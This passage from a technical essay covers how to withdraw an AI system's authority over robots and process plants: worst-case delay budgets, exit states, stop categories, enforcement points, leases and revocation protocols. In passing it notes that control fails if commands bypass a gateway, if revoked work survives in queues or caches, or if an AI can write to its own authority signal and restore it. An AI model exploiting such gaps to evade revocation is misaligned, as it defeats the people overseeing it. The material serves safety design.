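ISO 26262 calls for engineers to divide the FTTI among the stages but gives very little guidance on how, according to *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (2019). A common mistake is to give each stage its average delay. The next table shows the total calculated both ways for the warehouse robot, again with illustrative figures.

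| Stage | Typical delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.10 s | 0.30 s |
| Decision | 0.05 s | 0.20 s |
| Transmission | 0.02 s | 0.50 s |
| Actuation | 0.08 s | 0.15 s |
| Total | 0.25 s | 1.15 s |

The typical total is the 0.25 seconds in Or's example, well within the deadline of 1.125 seconds, but the worst-case total exceeds it. In the worst case, the robot would still stop 17 cm from the pallet, but it would have used 3 cm of the margin meant to cover errors in the other figures.

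Safety standards for industrial networks require engineers to use the worst-case total delay. Analog Devices reports that engineers calculate it by adding the maximum guaranteed time for each part, and that IEC 61784-3, a standard for safety communication, accepts measurements only as a plausibility check. The worst case also includes faults. OPC Foundation's *safety function response time* defines that time as the longest delay between a sensor's trigger and the actuator reaching a safe state when errors or failures are present. For a wireless link, the calculation must therefore include the full time the receiver waits before it treats silence as a lost connection. Similarly, a monitor that checks every 0.1 seconds adds the full 0.1 seconds rather than the average of 0.05, because a problem can begin just after a check.

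ISO 13855 gives more weight to measurement. According to Pilz, a designer can find the overall response time of a new machine by measuring it ten times and taking the highest value. This probably works for a mechanical brake, which behaves much the same each time, but it suits software less well. If one stop in a hundred has a long delay, ten measurements will miss it about 90% of the time. The problem would be worse if revocation had to wait for the AI model, because the robot models described earlier have no guaranteed maximum delay.

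It helps to record where each figure came from. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding, Cui and colleagues at Siemens label every delay in their budget as specified, configured or measured. They built a work cell for a two-legged Unitree G1 robot, with a light curtain across the open side and a safety controller that sends the stop command by radio. They could use established methods to assess the equipment up to the point where the command leaves the controller, but not to assess the robot's own reaction, which depends on its balancing software and on whether it is standing on one leg at the time. The evidence for the robot's reaction is therefore weaker than the evidence for the electronics, although the reaction may account for much of the total delay.

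### Starting the clock too late

An alarm sounds only after a problem has grown large enough to trigger it. Suppose the reactor's alarm sounds at 12 °C above normal, six minutes after the temperature starts to rise. An operator who has been told there are 12 minutes to act, and who starts counting at the alarm, might not act until 18 minutes after the rise began, three minutes after the reactor passed its limit.

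Engineers sometimes have good reason to measure process safety time from a point after the original failure. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts at the trip point, the reading at which a shutdown system acts, because the time of that failure may be unknown. This suits a shutdown system, which does nothing until the trip point. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025) avoids ambiguity about the starting point by dividing process safety time into the time until the process reaches the trip point and the response time available afterwards. In the reactor example, these are 10 and 5 minutes.

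An AI system's error may be detectable well before any instrument reading changes. For example, a bad temperature setpoint is visible as soon as the system writes it, while the temperature may take minutes to respond. Monitoring setpoints therefore leaves more time to withdraw the system's authority than monitoring the temperature alone.

### Load, slope, floor and wear

The robot's 1.1 seconds depend on a braking deceleration of 1.6 m/s². With 2.0 m of clear floor and the same speed, the result changes as follows:

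- On a wet floor that halves the deceleration, braking takes 0.90 m and leaves 0.75 seconds. A heavier load can have the same effect if the brakes cannot supply more force.
- On a dry slope that falls 5 cm per metre, braking takes 0.65 m and leaves 0.96 seconds.
- On a wet slope, braking takes about 2.3 m. The robot cannot stop in time even if revocation is instantaneous.

Testing each condition separately would show enough time in both cases but miss the collision that happens when they occur together. Speed matters even more, because braking distance grows with the square of speed, so lowering the speed leaves more time. At 2.4 m/s on a dry, level floor, braking takes up the entire 1.8 m outside the margin.

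A worst case can also be too mild because the designers did not foresee the kind of accident that later happens. In September 2008, an electrical fault at the Large Hadron Collider released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. Sakharov reports that the flow of helium was substantially greater than in the worst credible accident in an earlier risk analysis, and that this led to a reassessment and changes to the protection.

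Equipment also gets slower with age. Process engineers often require a safety function to respond in less than half the process safety time. Dearden calculates that this rule allows the response time to grow by about 7% a year, roughly doubling over ten years. He considers that much growth a sign of a questionable design. He suggests allowing 0.5% a year for electronics and electrical switches, and 2% for sensors and valves in clean service. Where deposits or corrosion could make a valve stick, he would start from 7% without better evidence, and test more often at first to find the real rate.

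If the reactor's cooling valve took 40 seconds to move instead of 20, the 12-minute deadline would barely change. The same slowdown in the compressor's recycle valve, from one second to two, would leave no time for detection, decision or transmission.

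## Choosing what the machine does when authority ends

Even when revocation meets its deadline, it may leave the machine in the middle of a task. A care robot may be holding a patient between a bed and a wheelchair. A two-legged robot falls if its motors lose power, and a reactor can go on producing heat that the cooling system must remove. Switching off any of these can cause harm, so the designer has to choose an *exit state*, the condition the machine reaches after revocation.

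Eide and Holt's *ARC-2* (2026), the sequel to their compliance scheme for robots, treats withdrawing authority and stopping the machine as separate acts. In their example, a patient may be hurt if the robot transferring them loses its authorisation halfway through. They argue that stopping carries its own risks, so deciding to stop needs the same risk assessment as deciding to continue.

Authority may also have to end when nothing dangerous is happening. In *Physical AI Safety*, an article in the trade magazine Automation World, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. Suppose the warehouse robot installs a software update that the site has not approved. It may drive faultlessly, but it no longer has permission to be in the aisle. Because there is no immediate hazard, it has time to put down its load before stopping, and an emergency stop would add risk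 without preventing any harm.

### Exit states that machines already have

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. The examples and risks in this table are illustrative.

| Category | What happens | Example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once and the machine stops without control | A conveyor that halts quickly by itself | A raised load may drop |
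| 1 | The machine brakes under control, then loses power | A wheeled robot with no load | A load may drop once the power is off |
| 2 | The machine brakes under control and keeps its power | An arm holding a crate | The motors can still move if a command gets through |

The category numbers are not a safety ranking. After a category 2 stop, the enforcement point must keep blocking the AI system's commands as long as the motors have power.

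Many production lines also use PackML, a standard set of machine states. An industry group developed it by extending ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, to packaging and assembly machines. OPC Foundation's *PackMLExecuteStateMachineType* defines two kinds of pause, hold and suspend. PackML also has two stronger responses, stop and abort:

- *hold*: the machine pauses for an internal reason, such as running low on material;
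- *suspend*: the machine pauses for an external reason, such as a blockage further down the line;
- *stop*: the machine comes to a controlled halt and needs a reset before it can start again;
- *abort*: the machine halts as fast as it safely can, usually after a serious fault, and someone must clear the fault before resetting it.

Hold and suspend are poor states for a machine to enter when authority is revoked. A suspended machine typically restarts without an operator once outside conditions return to normal, and a held machine can also restart when the internal problem clears. A robot that had lost its authority could therefore start work again as soon as a sensor reading improved. In both states, the machine may also "dry-cycle", running through its movements without making anything. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends resuming only after the problem has been resolved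 and the authority renewed. A PackML stop comes closer because it requires a reset, but a reset does not show that anyone has reviewed the authority.

In process plants, many valves have a *fail position*, which they take when they lose their air supply, power or control signal. A spring may push the valve open or closed, or the valve may stay where it is. In the example reactor, the cooling valve should fail open and the feed valve should fail closed. Revoking the AI system's authority triggers neither movement, because the PID loop still has power and sends a signal. The loop therefore also needs a safe setpoint for when authority is revoked.

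For automated road vehicles, the comparable idea is the *minimal risk condition*. SAE J3016, which defines the terms used for driving automation, describes it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. A car may reach it by pulling over, but that movement can cause harm, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after its first stop.

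Gill-Lakhowal notes that PackML, ISA-88, fail positions and existing safety functions may already provide the exits a plant needs, but advises engineers to check what each one covers. For example, a fail position designed for a power cut may not have been designed for an AI system that still has power but has lost its authority.

### Robots that have to balance

A robot that balances actively may have no safe way to lose power. A July 2026 Wall Street Journal report, carried by Mint, describes two-legged robots weighing nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg). A safety engineer told the paper that one could fall and crush someone if it lost power. Manufacturers said they knew of no serious injuries.

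Some robots go limp slowly instead of cutting power. In Rainbow Robotics' *emergency stop procedures*, the manual for a legged robot, the emergency button puts every joint into high damping. The joints resist outside forces but ignore commands, and the robot may settle to the floor. The company tells users to allow up to about one metre for safety-related stops on flat ground, and more on slopes. It reserves the button for real emergencies because repeated use can make the robot lose its balance. The button is therefore a poor way to stop a robot that has lost its authorisation when there is no emergency.

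*Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied a different kind of stop, in which a fallback controller brings the robot to a stable standing pose. The researchers recorded a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot, picking an object off a conveyor cart, carrying it to another area and putting it down. They then simulated what would happen if someone triggered the stop at different moments.

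The stop ended in a fall or collision in 28 to 29% of cases when triggered at moments sampled evenly along fully simulated runs, and in about 35% when the simulation started from states recorded on the real robot. Picking up and putting down were the riskiest phases, while steady walking was much safer. In most failures, the robot's upper body hit something while its legs stayed still. The fallback controller moved the body to the standing pose without taking the surroundings into account.

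This suggests that the robot needs a different way to stop when its hands are near the cart, such as drawing its arms back along a clear path before standing up straight. Sun and colleagues instead trained a neural network to predict whether the stop would succeed, so that the robot could stop while a stop would still work. But if picking up an object always involves moments when a stop would fail, stopping before them would also prevent the robot from doing its job.

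On five unseen runs with the physical robot, the network recognised 94.1% of the moments when a stop would fail, but also rejected 30% of the safe ones. With a stricter setting in simulation, it caught over 99% of the unsafe moments and rejected 38% of the safe ones. Sun and colleagues argue that this meets the risk-reduction requirements of safety integrity level (SIL) 2, a rating for the reliability of safety functions. But accuracy in simulated tests cannot establish a SIL rating, which applies to the whole safety function, including its hardware and development process.

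Speed also limits what the machine can do when authority ends. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, trained a controller to bring the G1 to a standing stop from whatever it was doing. In simulation, it succeeded in 96.4% of 179,650 attempts that started from recorded human movements. The success rate stayed above 94% at speeds below 2 m/s but declined at higher speeds, and the robot could no longer recover beyond around 2 to 3 m/s. On the physical robot, 28 of 30 stops failed during the hardest motion they tried. They inferred these failures from the output of their own predictors because they had not recorded the robot's pose.

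Long and colleagues acknowledge a gap in their method when a robot cannot stop now but could stop a moment later if it continued its current motion. A running robot, for instance, might need to put its other foot down first. Blocking the AI system's commands immediately would then require a fallback controller that can finish the step.

Self-balancing industrial robots do not yet have their own safety standard. According to the proposal for one, published by BSI, ISO 3691-4 on driverless trucks excludes them, the ISO 10218 standards for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 does not cover industrial settings. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO says it covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

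In June 2026, ISO 25785-1 was a committee draft out for consultation, so its requirements could still change. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that publication was planned for around May 2028, three years after the project's approval. The German standards body DIN also lists it as a planned European standard. The standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a patient-lifting robot on an open hospital ward would probably fall outside it. A separate second part, on integrating these robots into particular applications, is planned.

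### ARC-2's six steps

Eide and Holt propose a sequence for narrowing a robot's authority without abandoning its task at a dangerous point:

1. The robot loses its full authorisation and switches to a fallback mode with tighter limits.
2. It slows down and keeps only the autonomy it needs to reach a safe point in the task.
3. It continues to that point, for example by returning the patient to a supported position or setting the load down nearby.
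4. It asks a qualified person to take over, and reports its condition and what triggered the change.
5. If nobody takes over in time, it makes a category 1 or category 2 stop.
6. If it breaches a hard safety limit, for example through a collision or excessive force, it may have to make a category 0 stop immediately, whatever it is doing.

The sixth step is an alternative to the others, but in the patient example, cutting the power when the robot's arm bumps a bed rail could make the robot drop the person it is holding. A robot that lifts people would need brakes that hold the arm without power, or a different response to a collision during a lift.

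The sequence also does not specify what controls the robot during the first three steps. If the AI system continues to compute the motion, its authority has narrowed but not ended. That may be acceptable when a permit has expired. But if the AI system has misjudged where the patient is, a separate fallback controller would have to lower them, using sensor readings that do not depend on the AI system's judgement.

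Eide and Holt set no time limits for the steps, because the limits depend on the task. They leave it to each deployment's authorisation to specify how quickly a person must respond, what qualifications that person needs and what happens if nobody is available. Only the switch to the fallback mode has to happen within the revocation latency. The later steps need separate limits, based on factors such as how long the robot can support a patient.

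They report no validation in simulation or on working robots. They also leave open whether withdrawing authority counts as a safety function that needs a formal reliability rating. Their company develops governance tools for autonomous systems, so it has a commercial interest in such schemes. The sequence is useful as a list of questions for a designer, but there is no evidence yet that it reduces injuries.

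European law also distinguishes halting safely from switching off. Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act does not define that state for particular machines, so the designer has to choose it. The provision covers stops that a person starts and does not itself require automatic revocation. The EU has postponed this and other duties for high-risk systems, including the reporting duties in Article 73.

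### Choosing an exit for each phase

Since the danger of stopping changes during a task, a designer can choose exits phase by phase:

1. List the phases of the task, including start-up, handovers and cleaning.
2. For each phase, work out what happens if the machine freezes, loses power or carries on for a few seconds.
3. Choose an exit state, the controller that will bring the machine there, and how long it can stay there.
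4. Record who approved the exit and which version of the machine and task the approval covers.
5. Choose a default for when the phase is unclear.

Gill-Lakhowal recommends documenting who approved each exit, how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator, and what authority existed throughout the action. Putting the approval in writing also helps the people on shift. At the JSR plant described earlier, operators phoned a colleague to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI, and a written approval could have made that call unnecessary.

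The next table applies the procedure to a warehouse robot that has wheels and an arm and carries crates past people. The entries are illustrative.

| Phase | Exit state | Stop category | Reason | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving empty | Brake firmly, then cut power to the wheels | 1 | There is nothing to drop | Site safety engineer |
| Gripping a crate on the shelf | Freeze the arm and keep the grip | 2 | Letting go could tip the crate off the shelf | Site safety engineer |
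| Lifting or lowering | Hold the crate at its present height | 2 | Someone may be underneath | Robot maker and site safety engineer |
| Carrying past people | Brake gently, hold the crate and stay put | 2 | A hard stop could throw the crate, and backing away could hit someone | Site safety engineer and warehouse manager |
| Releasing a crate on the floor | Finish opening the gripper, draw the arm back, then cut power | 1 | The crate could catch on a half-open gripper | Site safety engineer |

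In their first paper, Eide and Holt give every robot the same fixed order for exceptional situations: secure any held object, announce what is happening, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. The table follows this order but omits the withdrawal when people are close, because reversing with a crate in a busy aisle may be more dangerous than standing still.

What the machine does when authority ends affects the revocation deadline. Suppose the crate starts to slide if the robot brakes harder than 1.0 m/s². Braking at that limit from 1.2 m/s takes 0.72 m and 1.2 seconds, compared with 0.45 m and 0.75 seconds for the harder stop. With 2.0 m of clear floor and the same 0.20 m margin, the gentler stop shortens the deadline from about 1.1 seconds to 0.9.

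If a person 2.0 m away is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, the gentle stop no longer works, because the two together cover 2.64 m while the robot brakes. If the robot were moving at 0.6 m/s, they would cover only 1.14 m, which leaves 0.3 seconds for revocation after subtracting the margin. The gentle stop therefore requires a lower speed limit near people, set before anything goes wrong.

The reactor needs different exits, because its heating, cooling and feed may each have to do something different.

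| Phase | Exit state | Reason | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming up, feed closed | Turn off the heating and keep the feed closed | No reaction has started | Process engineer |
| Running near normal temperature | Move gradually to a stored setpoint and keep the feed and cooling on | The AI system's last setpoint may be the problem | Process engineer |
| Running more than 10 °C above normal | Close the feed and open the cooling valve fully | The reaction can continue after the feed stops | Process safety engineer |
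| Changing to another product | Close the feed and use a setpoint that suits both products | The stored setpoint may be wrong for the new product | Process engineer and chemist |
| Cooling down | Continue cooling to a fixed temperature | Hot material may still react | Process engineer |

The stored setpoint cannot be a very low temperature, because if the feed continues while the reactor is too cold, unreacted material may build up and then react all at once when the vessel warms. Someone who understands the chemistry has to choose this setpoint and how fast the temperature may change. The separate shutdown system stays active throughout, in case the exit fails.

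Choosing what the machine should do when authority ends requires knowing which phase of its task it is in, and the AI system may report the phase incorrectly. A weight sensor in the gripper can show whether a robot is carrying a crate, and a position switch can show whether a reactor's feed valve is open. When the phase is uncertain, the default should be acceptable in every phase the machine might be in, so a robot that might be holding a crate should keep its grip.

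Many exits end with the machine waiting for a person, who may be late. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (2026) requires a robot to stay in a safe state and alert the operator when a transfer of control fails. Gao and colleagues call for a safe waiting behaviour if the takeover would take longer than the remaining safety margin allows. If a robot arm's battery can hold a crate in the air for 20 minutes but a technician takes 40 to arrive, the arm needs a mechanical brake, or the fallback controller must lower the crate once the floor beneath is clear.

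### One simple stop or several exits

Using the same stop in every phase lets workers learn what the machine will do, gives engineers only one manoeuvre to test, and means no sensor has to identify the phase. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a design in which the robot first tries to stop whenever its safety filter can find no acceptable action. Engineers verify this braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in which the robot is supposed to operate. If the stop fails, the robot tries reversing a short way, making a new plan or asking a person to take over.

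That order suits a wheeled robot that is stable when it stops. For the two-legged robot that Sun and colleagues studied, the single stop was neither reliable nor easy to verify, because the outcome depended on the floor and the position of the robot's arms. In simulation, the stop failed more often when the floor had more friction. The feet could not slip slightly as the robot braked, so its momentum tipped it over the edges of its feet.

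Adding exits can reduce harm, but the system may choose the wrong one. Long and colleagues gave their robot a second option, a damped fall, to use unless two predictors both indicated that it could stop upright. In 16,161 simulated cases similar to the training data, the standing stop would have failed 797 times, and the predictors approved only 31 of those stops. They also rejected 1,491 of the 15,364 stops that would have succeeded, which would have caused unnecessary falls. On unfamiliar human movements, a check combining both predictors still approved 18.5% of the stops that would fail.

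Whether those 1,491 extra falls are worthwhile depends on who is nearby. A slow collapse in an empty cell may only damage the robot, while one beside a worker could cause the injury that the stop was meant to prevent. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting a robot's collision rate together with how often it uses its fallbacks, since a robot can avoid collisions by stopping all the time. Reporting each exit separately would also reveal a robot that rarely hits anyone but often falls over.

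More exits also mean that the machine may have to keep moving after authority ends. Lowering a crate takes longer than freezing and depends on working sensors and motors. If authority was revoked because of a fault in the arm, the arm may be unable to lower the crate. Each exit that involves motion therefore needs a simpler one as a fallback, and engineers have to test the switch to it.

It is better to start with a single stop and add another exit only for phases where the analysis shows that stopping would do harm. The warehouse robot in the table could manage with two main behaviours: brake and cut the power when empty, or brake and hold when loaded. A weight sensor could determine which one is used. The reactor needs more because no single combination of feed, heating and cooling is safe in every phase.

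Designers can also change the machine so that it needs fewer planned responses when the AI loses authority. Brakes that engage when the power fails can hold a raised arm. Neura Robotics told the Wall Street Journal that its 80 kg two-legged robot collapses onto itself if it cannot recover its balance, which should reduce the area in which it could hit someone. Dexmate's robot has a wheeled base instead of legs, and the base holds the battery and electronics to keep the center of gravity low. The company's co-founder says the robot will not fall. Even if that is true, its long arms can still drop what they are carrying.

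## Building the path from the decision to the actuator

An exit state is useful only if the decision to end authority reaches a component that can act on the machine. An AI system's commands pass through several components on their way to a motor or valve, and each can serve as an enforcement point. Components close to the motor or valve act fastest and depend least on the AI system, but they cannot distinguish its commands from those of other sources. A component closer to the AI system can block that system's commands without blocking others, but the machine will still carry out any commands already let through.

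### Five places to block a command

The speeds in this table are typical orders of magnitude, and products vary.

| Enforcement point | Time to act | Independence from the AI system | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe torque off, in the motor drive | Milliseconds | High: a hardware circuit | Coasting and falling loads |
| Safety controller or safety instrumented system | Tens of milliseconds, or seconds where a valve has to move | High: its own sensors and program | Harm that stays within its fixed limits |
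| Robot controller | A few milliseconds, plus braking | Partial: it also carries out the AI system's motions | Motion caused by its own faults |
| Command gateway | Milliseconds, starting with the next command | Partial: it works only if there is no other route | Commands it has already forwarded |
| The AI service's credentials | Seconds to hours | Low: every other service has to check them | Queued, delegated and cached work |

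A motor drive makes a motor turn by switching power transistors on and off in a pattern. *Safe torque off* (STO) blocks the switching signals, so the motor can no longer produce torque. STO does not brake the motor, so if friction slowed the warehouse robot at only 0.2 m/s², the robot would coast 3.6 m, eight times its normal braking distance. STO also prevents every controller from driving the motor, including a fallback controller that was about to lower a crate. Many drives therefore also offer safe stop 1, which brakes the motor before removing torque.

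A *safety controller* is a separate computer that runs a small, fixed program on redundant hardware. It reads sensors such as light curtains and laser scanners, and triggers STO or a braked stop when a reading passes a limit. Process plants call their equivalent a *safety instrumented system*, and the example reactor's shutdown system is one. A safety controller does not react to a robot driving slowly to the wrong pallet, but it can take "authority withdrawn" as another input and respond with a stop that engineers have already tested.

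The robot controller is usually the last component that can identify the source of a motion command. It can discard the rest of an action chunk, brake along the planned path and keep hold of a load. In the reactor, the distributed control system (DCS) has this role and can reject the AI system's setpoints and load a stored one. But in both cases the same software carries out the AI system's commands and the stop, so one fault can affect both.

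The safety controller can compensate for this weakness by checking that the robot slows down. When the warehouse robot brakes at 1.6 m/s², its speed should fall from 1.2 to 0.88 m/s within 0.2 seconds. If the wheels are still turning much faster than that, the safety controller can apply the mechanical brakes and remove torque itself.

A *command gateway* is a program or device that every command from the AI system has to pass through. It can check who sent a command, whether that sender still has authority, and whether the command's values are within limits. Closing the gateway does not cancel a trajectory it has already forwarded. A gateway also fails if commands can bypass it, such as through a maintenance connection that someone left open.

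The AI service's credentials are the digital keys or tokens it uses to identify itself to other software. Revoking a token has no effect until another service detects the revocation. A service that checks tokens only at login may keep accepting commands over a connection that is already open.

Isolating the computer that runs the AI system has a similar limit, because it does not recall a trajectory that a robot has already received. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites an announcement by the chip maker NVIDIA of a platform that can use separate hardware to quarantine an AI agent if the agent tries to leave its restricted environment. The separate hardware should make the quarantine harder for the agent to prevent.

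### An authority signal on an industrial robot

Mitsubishi's industrial robots have a signal named *operation authority*. In one operating mode, an external programmable logic controller (PLC) sends the robot one movement command at a time. The robot suspends the movement if the PLC turns the signal off, or if someone turns the robot's mode switch from automatic to manual. The two devices then exchange a short series of signals:

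1. The robot stops, reports that the command is no longer running, sets its completion status to 30, meaning "suspended", and reports that the command has ended.
2. The PLC reads the status and withdraws its request.
3. The robot clears the status and the command data to zero.

This does more than a simple stop, because the PLC receives the reason the movement ended and the robot deletes the interrupted command. However, the robot deletes the command only after the PLC replies. A slow PLC does not delay the stop, but if the PLC has frozen, the old command data remains. An engineer would need to test what the robot does if authority is restored while that data remains.

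The two triggers may also lead to different exit states. Turning the mode switch cuts power to the servo motors, while the only stated effect of the PLC's signal is that the robot stops. An arm might therefore need its brakes to hold a crate after the switch is turned, but its motors to hold it after the PLC's signal.

If an AI system chose the movements and passed them to the PLC, the PLC would be the command gateway and the robot controller would enforce the withdrawal. A separate monitor could end the AI system's authority by having the PLC turn the signal off. The AI system must not be able to write to that signal, or it could restore its own authority. The signal is an operating function and does not replace the robot's emergency stop.

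### Revocation messages and leases

A monitor can end authority by sending a revocation message, but the machine carries on if the message doesn't arrive. The machine can instead hold a *lease*, which is authority that expires after a short fixed time unless the monitor renews it. To revoke a lease, the monitor stops sending renewals.

A message is usually faster. The warehouse robot's radio link typically delivers one in 0.02 seconds. If the link loses 1% of messages at random, a single revocation fails one time in 100, and three copies all fail one time in a million. But if the robot has driven out of radio range, no number of copies will reach it. The monitor may detect that the robot has not acknowledged the message, but it has no other way to stop the robot.

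With a lease, losing the link also stops the robot. The disadvantage is that the robot cannot distinguish a renewal that the link lost from one that the monitor withheld, so it sometimes stops when nothing is wrong. How often this happens depends on how many missed renewals in a row it tolerates. If the link loses each renewal independently with probability p, the average number of renewals before n consecutive misses is

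N = (1 − pⁿ) / ((1 − p) × pⁿ)

With 1% loss and a limit of three misses, N is about 1.01 million. At one renewal every 100 milliseconds, that is about 101,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

| Misses before the robot stops | Average time between nuisance stops | Longest wait after the last renewal | Distance at 1.2 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 seconds | 0.1 s | 0.12 m |
| 2 | 17 minutes | 0.2 s | 0.24 m |
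| 3 | 28 hours | 0.3 s | 0.36 m |
| 4 | 117 days | 0.4 s | 0.48 m |
| 5 | 32 years | 0.5 s | 0.60 m |

Raising the limit from three misses to five reduces nuisance stops from one every 28 hours to one every 32 years. It also delays the stop by 200 milliseconds, during which the robot travels 0.24 m.

The robot's deadline determines whether that is acceptable. With a pallet 2.0 m away, the warehouse robot had 1.125 seconds to complete every step before braking. The worst-case time budget totaled 1.15 seconds, including 0.50 seconds for transmission, which matches a limit of five misses. With a limit of four, the total falls to 1.05 seconds and meets the deadline. One robot would then have a nuisance stop every 117 days on average, but a fleet of 100 would have one every 28 hours.

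No lease in the table is short enough when a person is walking towards the robot from 2.0 m away, because the deadline is then 0.05 seconds. That case needs a scanner on the robot, wired to its safety controller.

These figures are optimistic because radio links tend to lose messages in bursts, for instance when a robot passes behind steel shelving. A link that goes silent for 0.4 seconds once an hour and is otherwise perfect would lose only 0.011% of renewals. If those losses were independent, the robot would miss three in a row about once in 2,300 years. But each silence blocks four renewals in a row, so a robot set to stop after three or four consecutive misses would stop every hour.

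Sending renewals more often would not help, because more of them would be lost in the same silence. The lease has to outlast the silences that occur in normal use, so engineers need to record losses along the robot's real route, at busy times, before choosing the lease's length. In this example, only the five-miss limit would avoid the hourly stops, but it exceeds the deadline by 0.025 seconds. Lowering the robot's speed from 1.2 to 1.18 m/s would make up the difference.

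The monitor should renew the lease, and only after completing a check each time. If the AI system renewed its own lease, each renewal would show only that its software was running. A separate program thread that sent renewals on a timer would be worse, since it could keep sending them after the monitor had frozen.

Renewals can also arrive late, because a network may hold several messages back and deliver them together. The robot should not treat a renewal sent half a second ago as new. One solution is for the robot to send the monitor a fresh random number, which the monitor returns with the renewal. The robot can then measure the renewal's age on its own clock, from the moment it sent the number. Similarly, for software, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, accept an expired lease as evidence that authority has ended only if the clock is authenticated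 and clock error and delay have stated limits.

A designer can combine the two methods. The message ends authority within a few hundredths of a second when the link works, and the lease limits how long authority can last when it does not. In both cases the machine should go to its planned exit state. The reactor has a deadline of 12 minutes, so a one-minute lease would leave ample time and should rarely lapse by accident. When it did lapse, the DCS would have to load the stored setpoint.

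### What survives when a credential is revoked

Zhu and Wang describe how work can continue after the authority for it has been revoked. A remote program works for two clients, A and B. Under A's authority, someone places a message in the program's queue and reserves a resource. A's controller then requests cancellation of the task and receives a confirmation. It revokes A's token and detects that its local process has exited. All three signs suggest that the work has stopped, but the message is still in the queue and the remote program can still act on it.

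Zhu and Wang examine two common protocols: the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to each other. In both, a cancellation asks the other side to try to stop, and an acknowledgement does not prove that every effect has ended.

An AI system that directs machines could leave the same kinds of work behind:

- *Queued commands.* A planner has given a robot three pallets to collect, and the robot keeps the list after the planner loses its token.
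- *Delegated work.* The planner has asked a second AI agent to run a conveyor, and that agent has its own token.
- *Cached permissions.* A gateway checked the planner's token at 9:00 and remembers the answer for ten minutes, so it accepts commands until 9:10 even if someone revokes the token at 9:01.

Shutting down everything that A's work has touched would go too far, because the remote program also has legitimate work from B. On a machine, the shared component might be the arm controller that a fallback controller needs to put down a load.

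### Proving that nothing can still act

Zhu and Wang call their solution *root-scoped quiescence*. The root is the original grant of authority, and quiescence means that nothing relying on that grant can produce a new effect. Their protocol works as follows:

1. *Cut.* A central record retires the grant's version number, and from then on nobody can issue or extend authority under it.
2. *Fence.* Each component where effects take place starts refusing work that carries the retired number.
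3. *Account for what remains.* Every outstanding task, token, message and timer has to end, lose its ability to act, or move to a different grant that is valid and sufficient by itself. If a component accepted something before its fence was in place, it must produce a record of it.
4. *Match transfers.* Each item that one component hands to another has a unique identity. Without this check, two components could both truthfully report that they were empty while a message was travelling between them.
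5. *Give a verdict.* The result is "quiescent", "not quiescent" if some work is known to remain, or "indeterminate" if evidence is missing. Running out of time never counts as success.

The tests show that the cut alone is not enough. In the main comparison, a worker process first reported that it had scheduled an action. The test program then sent a cancellation, which the worker acknowledged before presenting the action anyway. The action went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the single case with a cut but no fence. The component refused the action in both cases with a cut and a fence.

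The fence also held in two harder cases. In one, the researchers restarted the record-keeping system after setting the fence. In the other, a process that had opened the records before the cut tried to act on its outdated copy, much as a gateway with a cached permission would. The system made the process reload the current records and then refused the action.

All 17 test cases produced the result that Zhu and Wang had specified in advance. A separately written checker agreed with every result and rejected all 44 deliberately falsified records. The tests are good evidence that the program follows its design, but weak evidence about real deployments, because the actions were entries in a local file and no outside service took part. Zhu and Wang also prove that the design is safe under stated assumptions, including that every route to an effect passes through a component with a fence.

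They also prove a limit. If a remote service neither reveals its pending actions nor offers a way to block them, an idle service looks identical from outside to one holding a delayed action. No test can reliably tell the two apart, so the only accurate result is "indeterminate".

### Authority version numbers

Zhu and Wang's fence depends on comparing version numbers. Shajari (2026) studies that comparison in more detail in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, using a simulated trading system. Shajari calls the number an *authority epoch*. It goes up whenever the agent's permissions expand or shrink, and every approved action carries the number that was current at approval.

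Suppose the system approves an order under version 41 and places it in a queue. Before the order goes out, the system lowers the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, and the version number becomes 42. A program that compares the two version numbers rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit. Without that check, the program would treat everything in the queue as approved and send the order.

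In one test, Shajari moved the simulated market outside the conditions in which the agent had been evaluated. The agent lost permission to trade live, its largest permitted order fell from $10,000 to $1,000, and the version number of its permissions went from 1 to 2. When normal conditions returned, the agent regained its permissions under version 3, so an order left over from version 1 would remain invalid. Changing a dashboard's colour theme, which had no bearing on the agent's permissions, did not change the version number.

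In the test, the local gateway rejected an order with an outdated approval before the order reached the simulated broker. Shajari sent the order directly to the gateway, so the test did not cover a real queue. It also did not cover an outside broker, where permissions could change after the gateway's check but before the trade.

Comparing two numbers took 0.080 microseconds on average over three runs of 100,000 comparisons each, a figure Shajari describes as a lower bound. Recalculating the agent's permissions after a relevant change took 3.6 microseconds. Both measurements exclude networks, databases and the AI model, and come from a computer-security configuration of the software rather than the trading one.

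### From software to machines

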